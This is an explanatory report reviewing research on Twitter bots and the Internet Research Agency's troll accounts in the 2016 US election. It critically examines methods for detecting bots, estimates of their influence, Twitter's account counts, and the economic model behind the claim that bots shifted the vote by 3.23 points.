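### When the likely bots acted

Shao and colleagues looked at the first hour after links to the 1,000 most widely shared stories appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds. They conjecture that this early activity exposed many users to the articles and made the articles more likely to go viral.

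Automation alone could explain why bots posted these stories early. A program that tweets each new headline from a website will always be among the first to post it, whether or not the story later spreads widely. Because the researchers looked only at stories that did spread widely, the timing cannot show that early bots caused the spread. Testing that would require knowing how often bots were equally quick to post stories that did not spread.

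The accounts with the highest bot scores also tended to mention users with more followers. For example, one account mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 tweets, all linking to an Infowars article that claimed illegal immigrants had cast three million votes. Infowars published the article on 14 November 2016, so these tweets came too late to affect the election.

People who shared the articles retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people. Bessi and Ferrara had found the same in the wider election discussion. However, Ferrara (2019) reports in *Bots, elections, and social media* that people in that study replied much more to other people than to bots. He suggests that simple bots could not write anything worth answering. Retweeting requires no conversation, and many users evidently did not look closely at the account behind the message.

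Shao and colleagues also counted each article's tweets from likely bots and likely humans. Articles with more bot tweets had disproportionately more human tweets, but this pattern did not appear for articles from fact-checking sites. The researchers interpreted this as bots triggering human sharing. But the same pattern would appear if some stories were more exciting than others, since a popular story attracts many more people while the supply of bots stays limited. The data cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not control which stories bots shared.

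### Removing the bots in a simulation

Shao and colleagues came closest to a counterfactual by deleting accounts from a model of the retweet network. The network had 227,363 accounts and was built from retweets that carried low-credibility links between 16 May and 7 November 2016, so this part of the study does cover the campaign. The researchers removed accounts one at a time, along with every retweet those accounts had made or received, and measured how many retweets and how many different articles were left.

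Deleting the most-retweeted accounts first did the most damage to the network, and those accounts were mostly not bots. Deleting the accounts with the highest bot scores first was the next best way to reduce the number of articles, and it also worked well on the number of retweets once about 10 per cent of the accounts had been deleted. The researchers concluded that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots could virtually eliminate the spread of such links.

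This is less impressive than it sounds, because 10 per cent of the network is nearly 23,000 accounts. If 6 per cent of the network were likely bots, as in the random sample, there were fewer than 14,000 of them, so removing that many accounts would also have deleted thousands that the researchers themselves would have classed as human.

The model also assumes that nothing replaces a deleted account's activity. Twitter's data connects every retweet to the original tweet, so when the model deletes an account that first posted a link, all retweets of that post disappear too. Some of the people who retweeted it would have found the same article through another account or by visiting the site. The simulation therefore gives roughly an upper limit on the effect of removing the bots.

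In the 2017 version, the researchers compared tweets from likely bots whose profiles named an American state with a large sample of all tweets from August to October 2016. Bots claimed to be in Montana, Maine and Wisconsin more often than expected, but across all the states they were, if anything, slightly more active where the race was less close. Anyone can type any location into a profile, so this shows only that the operators did not systematically pose as residents of swing states. It does not show where the bots' readers lived.

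### The first debate

Rizoiu and colleagues tried to measure how much notice other users took of an account during the first debate, which counting links does not show. Using 6.5 million tweets by 1.45 million users, they estimated each user's influence from the retweets that followed the user's tweets.

Twitter credits every retweet to the original author. If Anna posts a message, and Ben and then Carol retweet it, the data does not show whether Carol got it from Anna or from Ben. A chain of five tweets has 24 possible routes, and a chain of a hundred has too many to list. The researchers therefore assigned each route a probability. Because a user is more likely to have retweeted someone with many followers, or something recent, each earlier tweet gets a weight equal to its author's number of followers multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time. The probability that a tweet was the source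 of a retweet is its share of the total weight.

If Anna has 3,000 followers and Ben, who retweeted her, has 1,000, then, ignoring the time factor, Carol got the message from Anna with probability 0.75 and from Ben with probability 0.25. The method squares these probabilities because it counts each one twice, once for how likely the route is and again for how likely the message was to travel along it. Ben's influence on Carol is 0.25², or 0.06. Anna's is 0.75² for the direct route plus 0.25² for the route through Ben, or 0.63. She also gets 1 for Ben's retweet, since he can only have got the message from her. Her tweet therefore scores 1.63 and Ben's scores 0.06. A user's influence is the average score of their tweets. On a simulated network where users' true influence was known, the method ranked users well, with a correlation of 0.88.

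By this measure, the average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. Accounts with scores above 0.6 again count as bots, and those with scores of 0.2 or less as humans. The average pro-Republican bot was twice as influential as the average pro-Democrat one, though that comparison includes only the 435 bots that took a side.

The study measured influence by retweets, which don't show whether anybody changed their mind. The average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but a small number of very popular accounts pulled the bots' average up. The median bot had 190 followers, fewer than the median human's 253.

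Some of those popular accounts may have belonged to organisations rather than social bots. The researchers warn that BotOrNot often flags organisations' accounts, but they kept them because they were interested in any highly automated behaviour. Since followers count directly towards influence, a few dozen large organisations could have produced much of the 2.5-fold difference. The researchers do not report how many such accounts they included.

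Rizoiu and colleagues also caution against the idea that bots dominated political activity on Twitter. Very influential users were more often pro-Democrat, which they link to the many public figures who supported Clinton, and most pro-Republican users had middling influence and were probably human. Likely humans outnumbered bots by about 28 to 1. The researchers calculated influence only per account, so they could not say whether bots collectively had more influence than people.

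### False news without the bots

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) asked in *The spread of true and false news online* why false stories spread further than true ones and whether bots were the reason.

"The spread of true and false news online" used verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers searched Twitter for replies that linked to a fact-check, traced each reply back to the tweet it answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. An original tweet together with its unbroken chain of retweets is a cascade. They found about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people.

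False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread further and faster than any other kind. Users who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true ones, so follower counts and activity cannot explain the gap. After allowing for such differences, a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

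The researchers had used the Indiana group's bot detector to remove bots before running this analysis. When they put the bots back, false news still spread further than true news. The results also held when they deleted every cascade that a bot had started, including the human retweets in it, and when they used a second detector and different cut-offs. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to people. They suggest that false stories are more novel and that people like to share new things, though they do not claim to have proved that novelty is the cause.

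Vosoughi and colleagues explained why false stories spread more than true ones, but bots could have spread false news without contributing to that difference. Suppose that people retweet a true story 100 times and a false one 170 times, and that bots add a fifth to each, bringing the totals to 120 and 204. The false story gets 1.7 times as many retweets as the true one with or without the bots, but the bots still added 34 retweets to it.

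Deleting a bot also doesn't delete its effects. If a person retweeted a story because she saw a bot's retweet, her retweet stays in the data and counts as human behaviour. Shao and colleagues similarly object that the study overlooked bots that reshare links people have posted. They add that it covered only fact-checked stories, whereas most articles from low-credibility sites never get checked. Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) reports that Filippo Menczer, one of Shao's co-authors, also warned against underestimating bots when the study came out, while Roy said he was "somewhat surprised" that they had not played a leading role.

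Still, the two studies are compatible, because a small group of likely bots can post a large share of the links to unreliable websites while people's own preferences explain why false stories spread more than true ones. The studies differ on the remedy, and there the evidence favours Vosoughi and colleagues, who tested how human sharing changed when they removed the bots in several ways. The claim that bots set off human sharing rests on timing and correlation. However, the data from Vosoughi and colleagues covers eleven years, and they did not run the bot test on the 2016 campaign alone.

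### What the bots said, and whether it was divisive

Bessi and Ferrara measured the tone of tweets about each candidate with a program called SentiStrength, which scored each tweet from −4 (strongly negative) to +4 (strongly positive). Tweets that mentioned Trump were more positive than tweets that mentioned Clinton, whether people or bots had written them. According to Ferrara, the bots that tweeted about Trump produced about 200,000 positive tweets and almost no negative ones. Motherboard reported that bots supporting Clinton mixed praise with criticism.

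The typical pro-Trump bot in this study praised him. That fits the worry that automation made Trump's support look larger and more enthusiastic than it was. It fits less well with the idea that bots stirred up hatred, which "divisive" usually suggests. None of the main studies measured whether bots' messages set groups of citizens against each other, which is a reasonable meaning of "divisive".

| Researchers | What they measured | How |
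|---|---|---|
| Bessi and Ferrara | Support for a candidate; tone | Hashtags; scores for words |
| Kollanyi and colleagues | Support for a candidate | Hashtags |
| Rizoiu and colleagues | Support for a party | 179 hashtags that they classified by hand |
| Shao and colleagues | Quality of the website | Lists by news and fact-checking organisations |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | Truth of the story | Verdicts of fact-checkers |

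Tone is a poor measure of hostility. A gleeful tweet about locking up Clinton could score as positive, and a sad tweet about a flood could score as negative. Partisanship is also a poor measure, since "I'm voting for Trump" takes a side without attacking anyone. Rizoiu and colleagues counted insults such as #crookedhillary and endorsements such as #trump2016 equally as pro-Republican, and only about 1 per cent of the debate tweets contained any partisan hashtag. Vosoughi and colleagues came nearest to measuring hostility when they analysed the replies to each story and found more disgust in the replies to false ones. However, they compared false stories with true ones, not bots with people.

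Some content is both false and divisive, as the story about the occult ritual surely was, but some is only one of the two. Twitter told the congressional investigators that bots had distributed misleading information about how to vote, which is false and could lose a candidate votes without turning people against each other. The emails that hackers stole from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, were divisive but real, and they did damage because they were real. WikiLeaks began publishing them in October 2016, and CNN's *Russian bots retweeted Trump nearly 500,000 times* (2018) reports Twitter's finding that automated accounts with links to Russia sent nearly 5 per cent of the tweets with the hashtag #PodestaEmails. Sorting stories into true and false would reveal little about those tweets.

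## Russian accounts: paid people and automated accounts

The Russia-linked accounts that Twitter found tweeting #PodestaEmails were automated, while the Internet Research Agency (IRA) mostly paid people to write posts. Descriptions of the 2016 election often merge these two groups and add Bessi and Ferrara's estimated 400,000 bots, whose owners nobody has identified. This makes the case sound stronger than the evidence for any one group, because it combines the large numbers from the bot studies with the IRA's hostile content and foreign purpose.

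### How the stories merged

Most of the public evidence about the IRA's American work came out well after Bessi and Ferrara published their estimate. In September 2017 Facebook announced that fake accounts had bought about 3,000 advertisements, which it later traced to the IRA. In February 2018 the special counsel Robert Mueller charged 13 Russians and three Russian organisations, mainly with conspiracy to defraud the United States (*Mueller Report*, 2019).

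Ferrara wrote an article about his bot research for general readers, first published on election day in 2016, and updated it after the indictment. The first sentence of the new version, *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, is about the 13 indicted Russians. The second gives his own finding that many participants in the online discussion were "biased robots created by unseen groups with unknown agendas". He does not claim in either sentence that the Russians ran the robots, but a reader who stops there will probably think so.

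Ferrara writes that the bots' operators could be political parties, foreign governments, other organisations or individuals. He also reports that the bots were overrepresented in southern states such as Georgia and Mississippi, and suggests that some of the operations may have been based there. The update does not connect any of the bots to any of the defendants.

In January 2018 Twitter said that it had linked about 3,800 accounts to the IRA and about 50,000 automated accounts to Russia. BetaNews' *Twitter admits that 670,000 people interacted with Russian propaganda bots* called the IRA's accounts "bot accounts", although the 670,000 people had mostly interacted with accounts run by paid staff. BuzzFeed News' *More Than 50,000 Russia-Linked Bots Tweeted About The Election* presented the count of automated accounts as news of "Kremlin-linked manipulation", although Twitter had linked those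 accounts to Russia and not to its government.

According to the *Mueller Report*, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) used both staff and bots on Twitter. The staff ran invented American personas, while a separate network of bots amplified existing content. Researchers who advised the Senate also found bots that were still active and that they thought the IRA had bought or repurposed. Nobody has published a reliable count of the IRA's bots, and the accounts that gained large followings were the personas.

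### Inside the Internet Research Agency

The fullest official account of the IRA's methods is the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts, funded and directed the IRA. In June 2014 two employees toured the United States to gather information, and by July 2016 its department targeting Americans had more than 80 staff. The often-quoted budget of $1.25 million a month covered a wider project that also operated in Russia and other countries, so it overstates what the IRA spent on the American election.

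Staff worked day and night shifts timed to American time zones, and managers gave them lists of American holidays so their posts would fit the calendar. They started each shift by turning on a proxy service that hid their computers' Russian IP addresses. They then received the day's themes and the conclusions readers were meant to reach. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments per shift.

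Internal documents that hackers leaked in 2014 set a different quota for Twitter, with each person running ten accounts and tweeting 50 times a day. If the 50 tweets were spread evenly over the ten accounts, each would have tweeted about five times a day. The Oxford group's threshold for classing an account as highly automated was ten times that, so its method would have missed these accounts.

Most posts were harmless, because staff first had to make each persona believable. The IRA's Facebook page "Army of Jesus", which had more than 216,000 followers when Facebook removed it, posted religious encouragement nearly every day in late October 2016. On 1 November it claimed that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious encouragement.

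The staff built audiences on opposite sides of the same arguments. "Stop All Invaders" opposed immigration and "Brown Power" supported immigrants' rights. "Being Patriotic" defended gun ownership, and "Blacktivist" protested against police violence. John Kelly, a social media analyst who advised the committee, found that the same computer had been used to register and operate accounts posing as left-wing and right-wing Americans.

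In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA) organised two opposing events outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Its "Heart of Texas" page called a protest against Islam, and its "United Muslims of America" page called a rally to defend Islamic knowledge at the same time. Real people came to both and shouted at each other. Promoting the two events cost $200. Later that summer the IRA organised pro-Trump rallies in Florida and paid someone to play Clinton in a cage on a flatbed truck.

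Advertisements were a small part of the operation. The IRA spent about $100,000 on nearly 3,400 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram over two years. Of the 1,519 that people saw before the election, 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump. The IRA aimed 55 pre-election advertisements at Wisconsin and 32 at Michigan, both deciding states, and these were overwhelmingly about police brutality.

Almost all Russian election advertising on Twitter came from RT, Russia's state broadcaster, which advertised under its own name. In *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*, Edgett (2018) told the Senate on Twitter's behalf that two RT accounts had spent $516,900 on advertising in 2016, including $234,600 on advertisements shown in the United States. The seven other Russian-linked advertisers that Twitter found had spent a total of $2,282.

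### Whom the posts favoured

The committee found that the IRA's posts favoured Trump and attacked Clinton almost without exception. Managers told staff to criticise "Hillary and the rest (except Sanders and Trump—we support them)", and reprimanded one employee for writing too few posts attacking Clinton. Right-wing personas urged people to vote for Trump, while personas aimed at Black Americans told them to stay at home or vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. The IRA targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and over 66 per cent of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race.

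Only about 6 per cent of the IRA's tweets, 7 per cent of its Facebook posts and 18 per cent of its Instagram posts named Trump or Clinton, counting posts from before and after the election. The committee argued that these shares are a poor guide to the IRA's intent, because the harmless posts were used to build an audience for the few that mattered. "Army of Jesus" supports that argument. But even if the IRA intended to influence voters, its posts may not have done so.

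The IRA's staff deliberately set Americans against one another, which none of the bot studies had shown of bots.

### Five types of account

Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, started from a list of 3,841 account names that Twitter associated with the IRA, which the House Intelligence Committee had published. They collected the accounts' tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 and removed accounts that tweeted mainly in languages other than English, most of them in Russian. This left 1,311 accounts with 1.9 million tweets. They read each account's posts and sorted 1,133 of the accounts into five types. When they separately classified the same 50 accounts, they agreed almost perfectly.

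| Type | Accounts | Tweets | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | Supported Trump; attacked Democrats and moderate Republicans |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | Wrote mainly about race and identity; attacked Clinton and praised her rival Bernie Sanders |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | Posed as local news services and mostly linked to real local news |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Played word games on Twitter, sometimes with political jokes |
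| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | Spread an invented story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys in 2015 |

These totals include more than a year of tweets sent after the election, when the IRA became more active, so they don't show how much of each kind voters could have seen. They also show that the IRA bore little resemblance to the usual picture of a botnet repeating one slogan. Linvill and Warren compared the accounts to interchangeable parts because operators switched between types within a working day as events required. *Troll Factories*, the published version (Linvill and Warren, 2020), extended the period to 2009–2018 and kept the same five types.

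Linvill and Warren assumed that people ran all the accounts on the list. That may not be true of the News Feed accounts, which sent more than 10,000 tweets each on average, at a far steadier daily rate than the trolls. Software could easily have posted links to local news at that rate, but the researchers did not test for automation.

On 6 October 2016, the day before WikiLeaks began publishing John Podesta's emails, the IRA's accounts sent nearly 18,000 tweets, and the Left Trolls were especially busy. The researchers suspected that the IRA was trying to stir up Sanders's supporters before the release, which would mean that its managers knew it was coming. The Senate committee found no clear connection. The trolls' output varied so much from day to day that a surge could fall just before a major event by chance.

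### Twitter's two counts

Twitter (2018) gave separate figures for the two sets of accounts in a January statement. The figures come from a review of activity between 1 September and 15 November 2016.

| | IRA accounts | Russia-linked automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 3,841, of which Twitter later withdrew 228 | 50,258 |
| Connection | To one company | To Russia, by at least one technical sign |
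| Tweets in the period | 175,993, about 8.4 per cent of them on the election | Only election tweets counted |
| Share of all election tweets | Less than 0.01 per cent | About 1 per cent |

The figures in the last row have to be calculated. In October 2017, Twitter told the Senate that the first 36,746 automated accounts it had found wrote about 1.4 million election tweets, or 0.74 per cent of the total. That implies a total of about 190 million. The IRA wrote about 14,800 of these, which is 8.4 per cent of its 175,993 tweets. If the 13,512 automated accounts that Twitter added in January tweeted as often as the earlier ones, the automated share rises to about 1 per cent.

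The Senate committee gives much larger totals for the IRA, nearly 8.5 million tweets in one place and 10.4 million in another. Both totals start in 2009, when the accounts mainly addressed Russians, and 57 per cent of the tweets were in Russian.

Twitter made some mistakes when it connected the first set of accounts to a particular organisation. It later decided that 228 of the accounts belonged to an operation in Venezuela, which leaves 3,613, and it restored a few others to legitimate users. Linvill and Warren found 18 accounts on the list that seemed to belong to ordinary people and six that sold things such as diets and payday loans. An earlier list had included at least four people whom they and journalists traced and spoke to. In the headline of a story about people wrongly included, Wired called it "Twitter's list of Russian bots", although it was a list of trolls.

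Twitter identified the second set with a much looser test. It told the Senate in October 2017 that it counted an account as Russian-linked if it met any one of several criteria, including a Russian email address or phone carrier, Cyrillic letters in the display name, frequent tweets in Russian, and a single login from a Russian internet address. The test therefore counted some harmless accounts, possibly including those of Russian émigrés who automated their retweets. It probably also missed some accounts run by careful operators, such as IRA employees who used American email addresses and always connected through a proxy. Nobody knows which error was larger. The Senate committee noted that Twitter could not definitively tie these accounts to the IRA.

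Even if accurate, Twitter's count of 50,258 Russian-linked accounts covers only a small part of the automation that the Oxford group measured. If all of those accounts had been among Bessi and Ferrara's 400,000 bots, seven in eight of the bots would still have had no known link to Russia.

### How many people the posts reached

Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans may have come into contact with IRA posts between 2015 and 2017, a figure that both Mueller and the Senate committee repeated. It counts everyone to whom Facebook served at least one IRA post in those years, including the months after the vote. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million people saw the IRA's advertisements, and 56 per cent of the advertisement views came after election day. About a quarter of the advertisements reached no one.

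Twitter first notified 677,775 Americans who had followed an IRA account, or retweeted or liked one of its tweets, during the election period. It then widened the categories and notified about 1.4 million people. Twitter said the notices would not reach everyone who had seen the posts, and that most of the engagement involved a very small number of accounts.

The best known of the IRA's personas was @TEN_GOP, which pretended to speak for Tennessee Republicans. It had more than 150,000 followers when Twitter closed it in August 2017, compared with 13,400 for the real state party. Members of Trump's circle, including his son Donald Trump Jr., retweeted it. More than 40 American journalists quoted another persona, "Jenna Abrams", so some of the IRA's posts reached people who had never used Twitter. But follower totals from 2017 overstate the audience in 2016, and they don't show how many followers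 could vote or were still undecided. Eady and colleagues later studied that question using survey data.

Mueller established that the IRA worked to help Trump, but he did not try to measure its effect on votes. CNN (2019) summarised his account as describing a campaign to sow discord that "eventually" turned to supporting Trump. One IRA employee recalled opening champagne on the morning after the vote and saying "We made America great". This is good evidence that the staff wanted Trump to win but poor evidence that their work contributed to his victory, since people paid to influence an election have reason to believe they succeeded.

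### The 2017 assessment and the 2025 releases

The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published a joint assessment of Russian interference on 6 January 2017. They judged that Russia had tried to undermine faith in the democratic process, denigrate Clinton and help Trump when possible. They did not assess whether this had changed the outcome, explaining that their job was to study foreign actors and that they did not analyse American politics or public opinion. The assessment therefore does not confirm that Russia elected Trump or that it made no difference.

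In July 2025 the CIA released a review that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered. The reviewers criticised how the agencies had produced the assessment, including the rushed timetable and the unusually close involvement of agency heads. They also thought the CIA had been too confident in its judgement that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had wanted Trump to win. They did not dispute that Russia had interfered.

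Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went much further and accused Obama administration officials of manufacturing intelligence. Her office (ODNI) released documents from late 2016 in which officials judged that cyberattacks on election infrastructure had not altered the result. That does not contradict the assessment, since the agencies had never claimed that Russia changed vote counts. ODNI also released a House Intelligence Committee staff report that criticized the evidence that Putin preferred Trump.

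The dispute is about what Putin wanted and how the agencies reached their judgement, and it has little effect on the social media findings. Those findings rest mainly on the indictment, statements by former employees, and records that Facebook, Twitter and Google handed over after the assessment appeared. The releases bear most directly on the Senate committee's claim that the IRA helped Trump at the Kremlin's direction, for which the committee cited both the assessment and Mueller. They do not affect the evidence that the IRA told its staff to support Trump, or Twitter's counts of accounts and tweets.

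## The working paper behind the 3.23-point figure

The figure of 3.23 percentage points comes from *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions* (2018), by the economists Yuriy Gorodnichenko of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera, both then at Swansea University in Wales. They calculated that bots lowered Trump's share of the vote by 3.23 points, though writers usually quote the figure as the number of points that bots added.

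Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera published the research in May 2018 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' research before journals have reviewed it. The paper covered the 2016 US election and the British referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union ("Brexit"). They made weaker claims in the revised version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), published in the *European Economic Review*.

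### The tweets

The economists used Twitter's streaming service, which delivers public tweets containing chosen keywords as people post them. They collected American tweets from 8 October to 8 December 2016, so half of the period fell after the vote. Their 11 keywords included "Trump", "Clinton", "ImWithHer" and "BlackLivesMatter". They collected 181.6 million tweets and kept 174.3 million after dropping those not in English and those that contained only a link.

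They then kept only the tweets they could classify as pro-Trump or pro-Clinton. A tweet counted as pro-Trump if it contained at least one of 17 keywords, such as "draintheswamp" or "lockherup", and none of 25 pro-Clinton keywords, such as "strongertogether" or "dumptrump". The pro-Clinton rule was the reverse. Only 7.2 million tweets, or 4 per cent, met either rule, and all the later results are based on them.

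Some of the keyword choices are doubtful. "Trumpwon" counted as pro-Trump, although a dismayed Clinton supporter could easily have tweeted it on 9 November. "MAGA", the short form of Trump's slogan, is on neither list. Gorodnichenko and colleagues admit that their search may have missed tweets with such short forms, and argue that this would only make them underestimate the effect of pro-Trump tweets. That may be right about how strongly Trump's supporters responded to bots, but the vote calculation depends on the balance between the two sides, which missing tweets from one side distort.

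The streaming service also delivered at most 1 per cent of all public tweets at any moment, sending a random sample when there were more. The economists thought their subject was too small for this to matter, estimating hundreds of thousands of election tweets a day. But 181.6 million tweets in two months is almost three million a day, or about 2,000 a minute. They put the limit at roughly 3,500 a minute, so the busiest hours probably exceeded it. A random sample should leave the candidates' shares about right, but it would flatten the bursts that the later analysis relies on.

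### Four rules for finding bots

Gorodnichenko and colleagues did not use Botometer to classify the accounts. They marked an account as a possible bot on a given day if it met any one of four conditions:

1. It posted an unusually large number of tweets. For the American data the threshold was 15 a day in 2018 and 10 in 2021.
2. It tweeted a lot between midnight and six in the morning, Eastern Time. The threshold fell from 10 tweets to five.
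3. It posted the same text three or more times.
4. Its owner had opened it on or after 15 July 2016, when Trump announced his running mate, and it had tweeted unusually often for its age.

In the 2021 version, an account counted as a bot if it met a condition on more than half of its days in the data, and as human otherwise. The threshold of ten tweets came from earlier research, which found that people tweeted about twice a day on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Ten is about four standard deviations above that average.

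By these rules, 1,754 accounts were bots, a far smaller share than the 15 per cent Bessi and Ferrara had estimated. The bots wrote 8 per cent of the tweets. On average, a bot posted about 22 tweets a day and a human about two.

The rules measure how much an account tweets and when, so they catch enthusiastic people as well as bots. Midnight in New York is 9 p.m. in California, so a Californian who posted five election tweets between then and bedtime met the second condition. The economists report similar results with Pacific Time, however. Kreil (2019) applied the Oxford group's threshold of 50 tweets a day to about 307,000 accounts of people and organisations whose identity Twitter had verified, and 4,475 of them passed it over nine days in 2018. He counted tweets on every subject, though, while the economists had only election tweets.

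Two of the bots that Gorodnichenko and colleagues give as examples tweeted about the American election. One supported Trump, and all 19 tweets they print from it are retweets, so it could well be a program. The other opposed Trump and had been posting about 87 tweets a day since 2010. It answered other users by name, traded insults with them and defended the Clintons' marriage. Bots in 2016 were poor at conversation, so this account looks much more like a person.

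The economists checked their rules in several ways. Half of the accounts they called bots had since closed or been suspended by Twitter, compared with about 20 per cent of the humans. This suggests that many of the supposed bots were troublesome, though Twitter also suspends people for abuse. On the Brexit data, their results were similar to Botometer's for 90 per cent of accounts. But their rules labelled only 0.24 per cent of those accounts as bots, so labelling every account human would have agreed with Botometer about as often. If "similar" means the same label, Botometer must have counted about forty times as many bots as they did.

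The researchers' earlier estimate was far higher. Herald.Wales' *Brexit bots increased division*, a report on a previous stage of the research, put bots at about 20 per cent of the users in the Brexit sample.

### How people responded to the bots

The economists first took every original tweet with more than five retweets and counted its new retweets in each ten-minute interval for two hours. Most came in the first ten minutes, and almost none came after two hours. In 2018 they wrote that people reacted much more strongly to tweets from other people than to tweets from bots. By 2021, with the lower thresholds, the difference had become slight.

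They also argued that bots influenced people but were hardly influenced by them. In the 2018 version, people made 80 to 90 per cent of the retweets of bots' messages, while bots made only 5 to 10 per cent of the retweets of people's messages. But people ran 99.8 per cent of the accounts, so they would make most of the retweets of almost anything. A typical bot retweeted 11.4 times a day, compared with 0.5 times for a typical human.

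Retweets leave out the new messages that a bot's tweet may prompt, so the main analysis counts all tweets. The economists divided time into ten-minute intervals and sorted the tweets in each into four groups, by pro-Trump humans, pro-Clinton humans, pro-Trump bots and pro-Clinton bots. They then estimated how well bots' tweets in one interval predicted humans' tweets in the same interval and in later ones, up to four hours ahead. For pro-Trump humans the equation is:

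ln *H*(*t*+*h*) = Σ *a*ₖ ln *B*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *b*ₖ ln *B′*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *c*ₖ ln *H*(*t*−*k*) + Σ *d*ₖ ln *H′*(*t*−*k*) + day and hour terms + error

Here *H* and *B* are the numbers of tweets by pro-Trump humans and pro-Trump bots in an interval, and *H′* and *B′* are the same for Clinton's side. *h* is the number of intervals ahead being predicted, and *k* is the number of intervals back in the data, up to 24, or four hours. The day and hour terms account for busy days and for the usual hourly pattern of tweeting on each day of the week. The economists estimated the equation separately for each value of *h*, a technique called local projection.

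The most important coefficient is *a*₀, the response to pro-Trump bots in the current interval. Because the equation uses logarithms, *a*₀ gives the percentage change in human tweets that goes with a 1 per cent change in bot tweets. Suppose humans post 100 tweets and bots post 10 in an average interval, and *a*₀ is 0.1. One more bot tweet is a rise of 10 per cent, which goes with a 1 per cent rise in human tweets, or one more tweet. The economists call the number of extra human tweets that go with one more bot tweet the multiplier.

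In the Brexit data, each tweet from a pro-Leave bot was associated with about two new tweets from pro-Leave humans, and each tweet from a pro-Remain bot with about 0.7 new tweets from pro-Remain humans. Tweets from the other side's bots had little effect. In the American data, Trump's supporters likewise responded mainly to pro-Trump bots and Clinton's to pro-Clinton bots, and most of the response was over within a few hours.

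The tone of people's tweets also tended to match that of the bots' tweets, as measured by TextBlob, a program that scores the words in a message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Its scores are crude. For example, a tweet that included "JAIL THE CLINTON MAFIA lol" got 0.35.

If these results are right, bots mostly prompted people to repeat opinions they already held, which Gorodnichenko and colleagues call an echo chamber. It is hard to see how bots could have converted many voters this way. Any effect on the election more likely came through turnout, if a burst of tweeting made supporters keener to vote.

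### Whether the bots came first

In the equation, the terms for bots start with the current ten-minute interval (*k* = 0) and the terms for humans start with the one before (*k* = 1). This builds in the economists' main assumption, that people can react to a bot within ten minutes but bots do not react to people that fast. When bots and humans both become more active in the same interval, the method therefore treats the bots as the cause.

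The working paper's own pro-Trump example casts doubt on its method of attributing increases in human tweets to bots. A bot that retweets Trump's supporters whenever they post will respond to them within seconds, so some of the rise in human tweets that the method attributes to the bot will be what triggered it. The average bot retweeted more often than it posted original tweets, so this could be common.

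In support of the assumption, the 2021 version cites tweets about Brexit from 11 June 2016, when England and Wales both played in the European football championship. People's tweets fell sharply during the matches, while the bots' tweets hardly changed. This suggests that many of the bots ran on a schedule, but the test covers only two matches on one day in Britain, and the economists report no such test for the American accounts.

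News could also prompt both groups to tweet at the same time. When a story breaks, programs that post headlines and people who read them may all tweet about it within ten minutes, and the programs will often be quicker. Gorodnichenko and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adding a measure of news to the equation. They counted how many stories in the news feeds of 50 American media outlets mentioned the election, Trump or Clinton in the headline or summary during each interval. Adding this measure barely changed the estimates.

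The check makes the headline explanation less likely, but it gives a sensational leak the same weight as a routine item about a rally. It also leaves out whatever people saw live on television or on Twitter before any outlet had reported it. One of Trump's own tweets could prompt supporters and automated accounts to react at the same time and not appear in a news feed for an hour.

In the 2021 version, the economists write that they show causality only in the sense of Clive Granger, an economist who proposed that one series "causes" another if it helps to predict it. A falling barometer meets this definition because it helps to predict storms, although it doesn't produce them.

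### From tweets to votes

To estimate the bots' effect on the vote, the economists needed to know how people would have tweeted without the bots and how many votes a change in tweets would shift.

For the first, they predicted the bots' tweets in each interval from earlier traffic and called the difference between the actual and predicted tweets a "shock". A shock is positive when bots tweet more than expected and negative when they tweet less. They then estimated how people's tweets respond to these shocks and calculated the tweets people would have written if every shock had been zero. They labelled this counterfactual "no bot". On 7 November, the day before the vote, 48.42 per cent of the human tweets that took a side were pro-Trump, compared with 53.89 per cent in the counterfactual.

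The label is misleading because setting the shocks to zero doesn't remove the bots. A bot that tweets exactly as much as expected already has a shock of zero. Shocks calculated this way also average out to zero over the whole two months. The counterfactual is therefore closer to an election in which bots kept to their usual pattern than to one without bots, and the 5.47-point gap comes from unexpected rises and falls in their tweeting.

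In the second step, the economists calculated the share of each state's human tweets on 7 November that were pro-Trump, using the locations that about three-quarters of users give in their profiles. They compared these shares with Trump's share of the two-party vote (the votes for him and Clinton). The line that best fits the states has a slope of 0.59, so a state with a pro-Trump tweet share ten points higher than another's typically gave Trump about six points more of the two-party vote.

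Multiplying the gap by the slope gives the famous figure:

53.89 − 48.42 = 5.47

5.47 × 0.59 = 3.23

The share is higher without the bots' shocks, so in this calculation bots reduced the pro-Trump share of tweets and with it Trump's vote share. The economists explain in parentheses that pro-Clinton traffic surged just before the vote while pro-Trump traffic was steadier, so bots "helped" the Clinton campaign.

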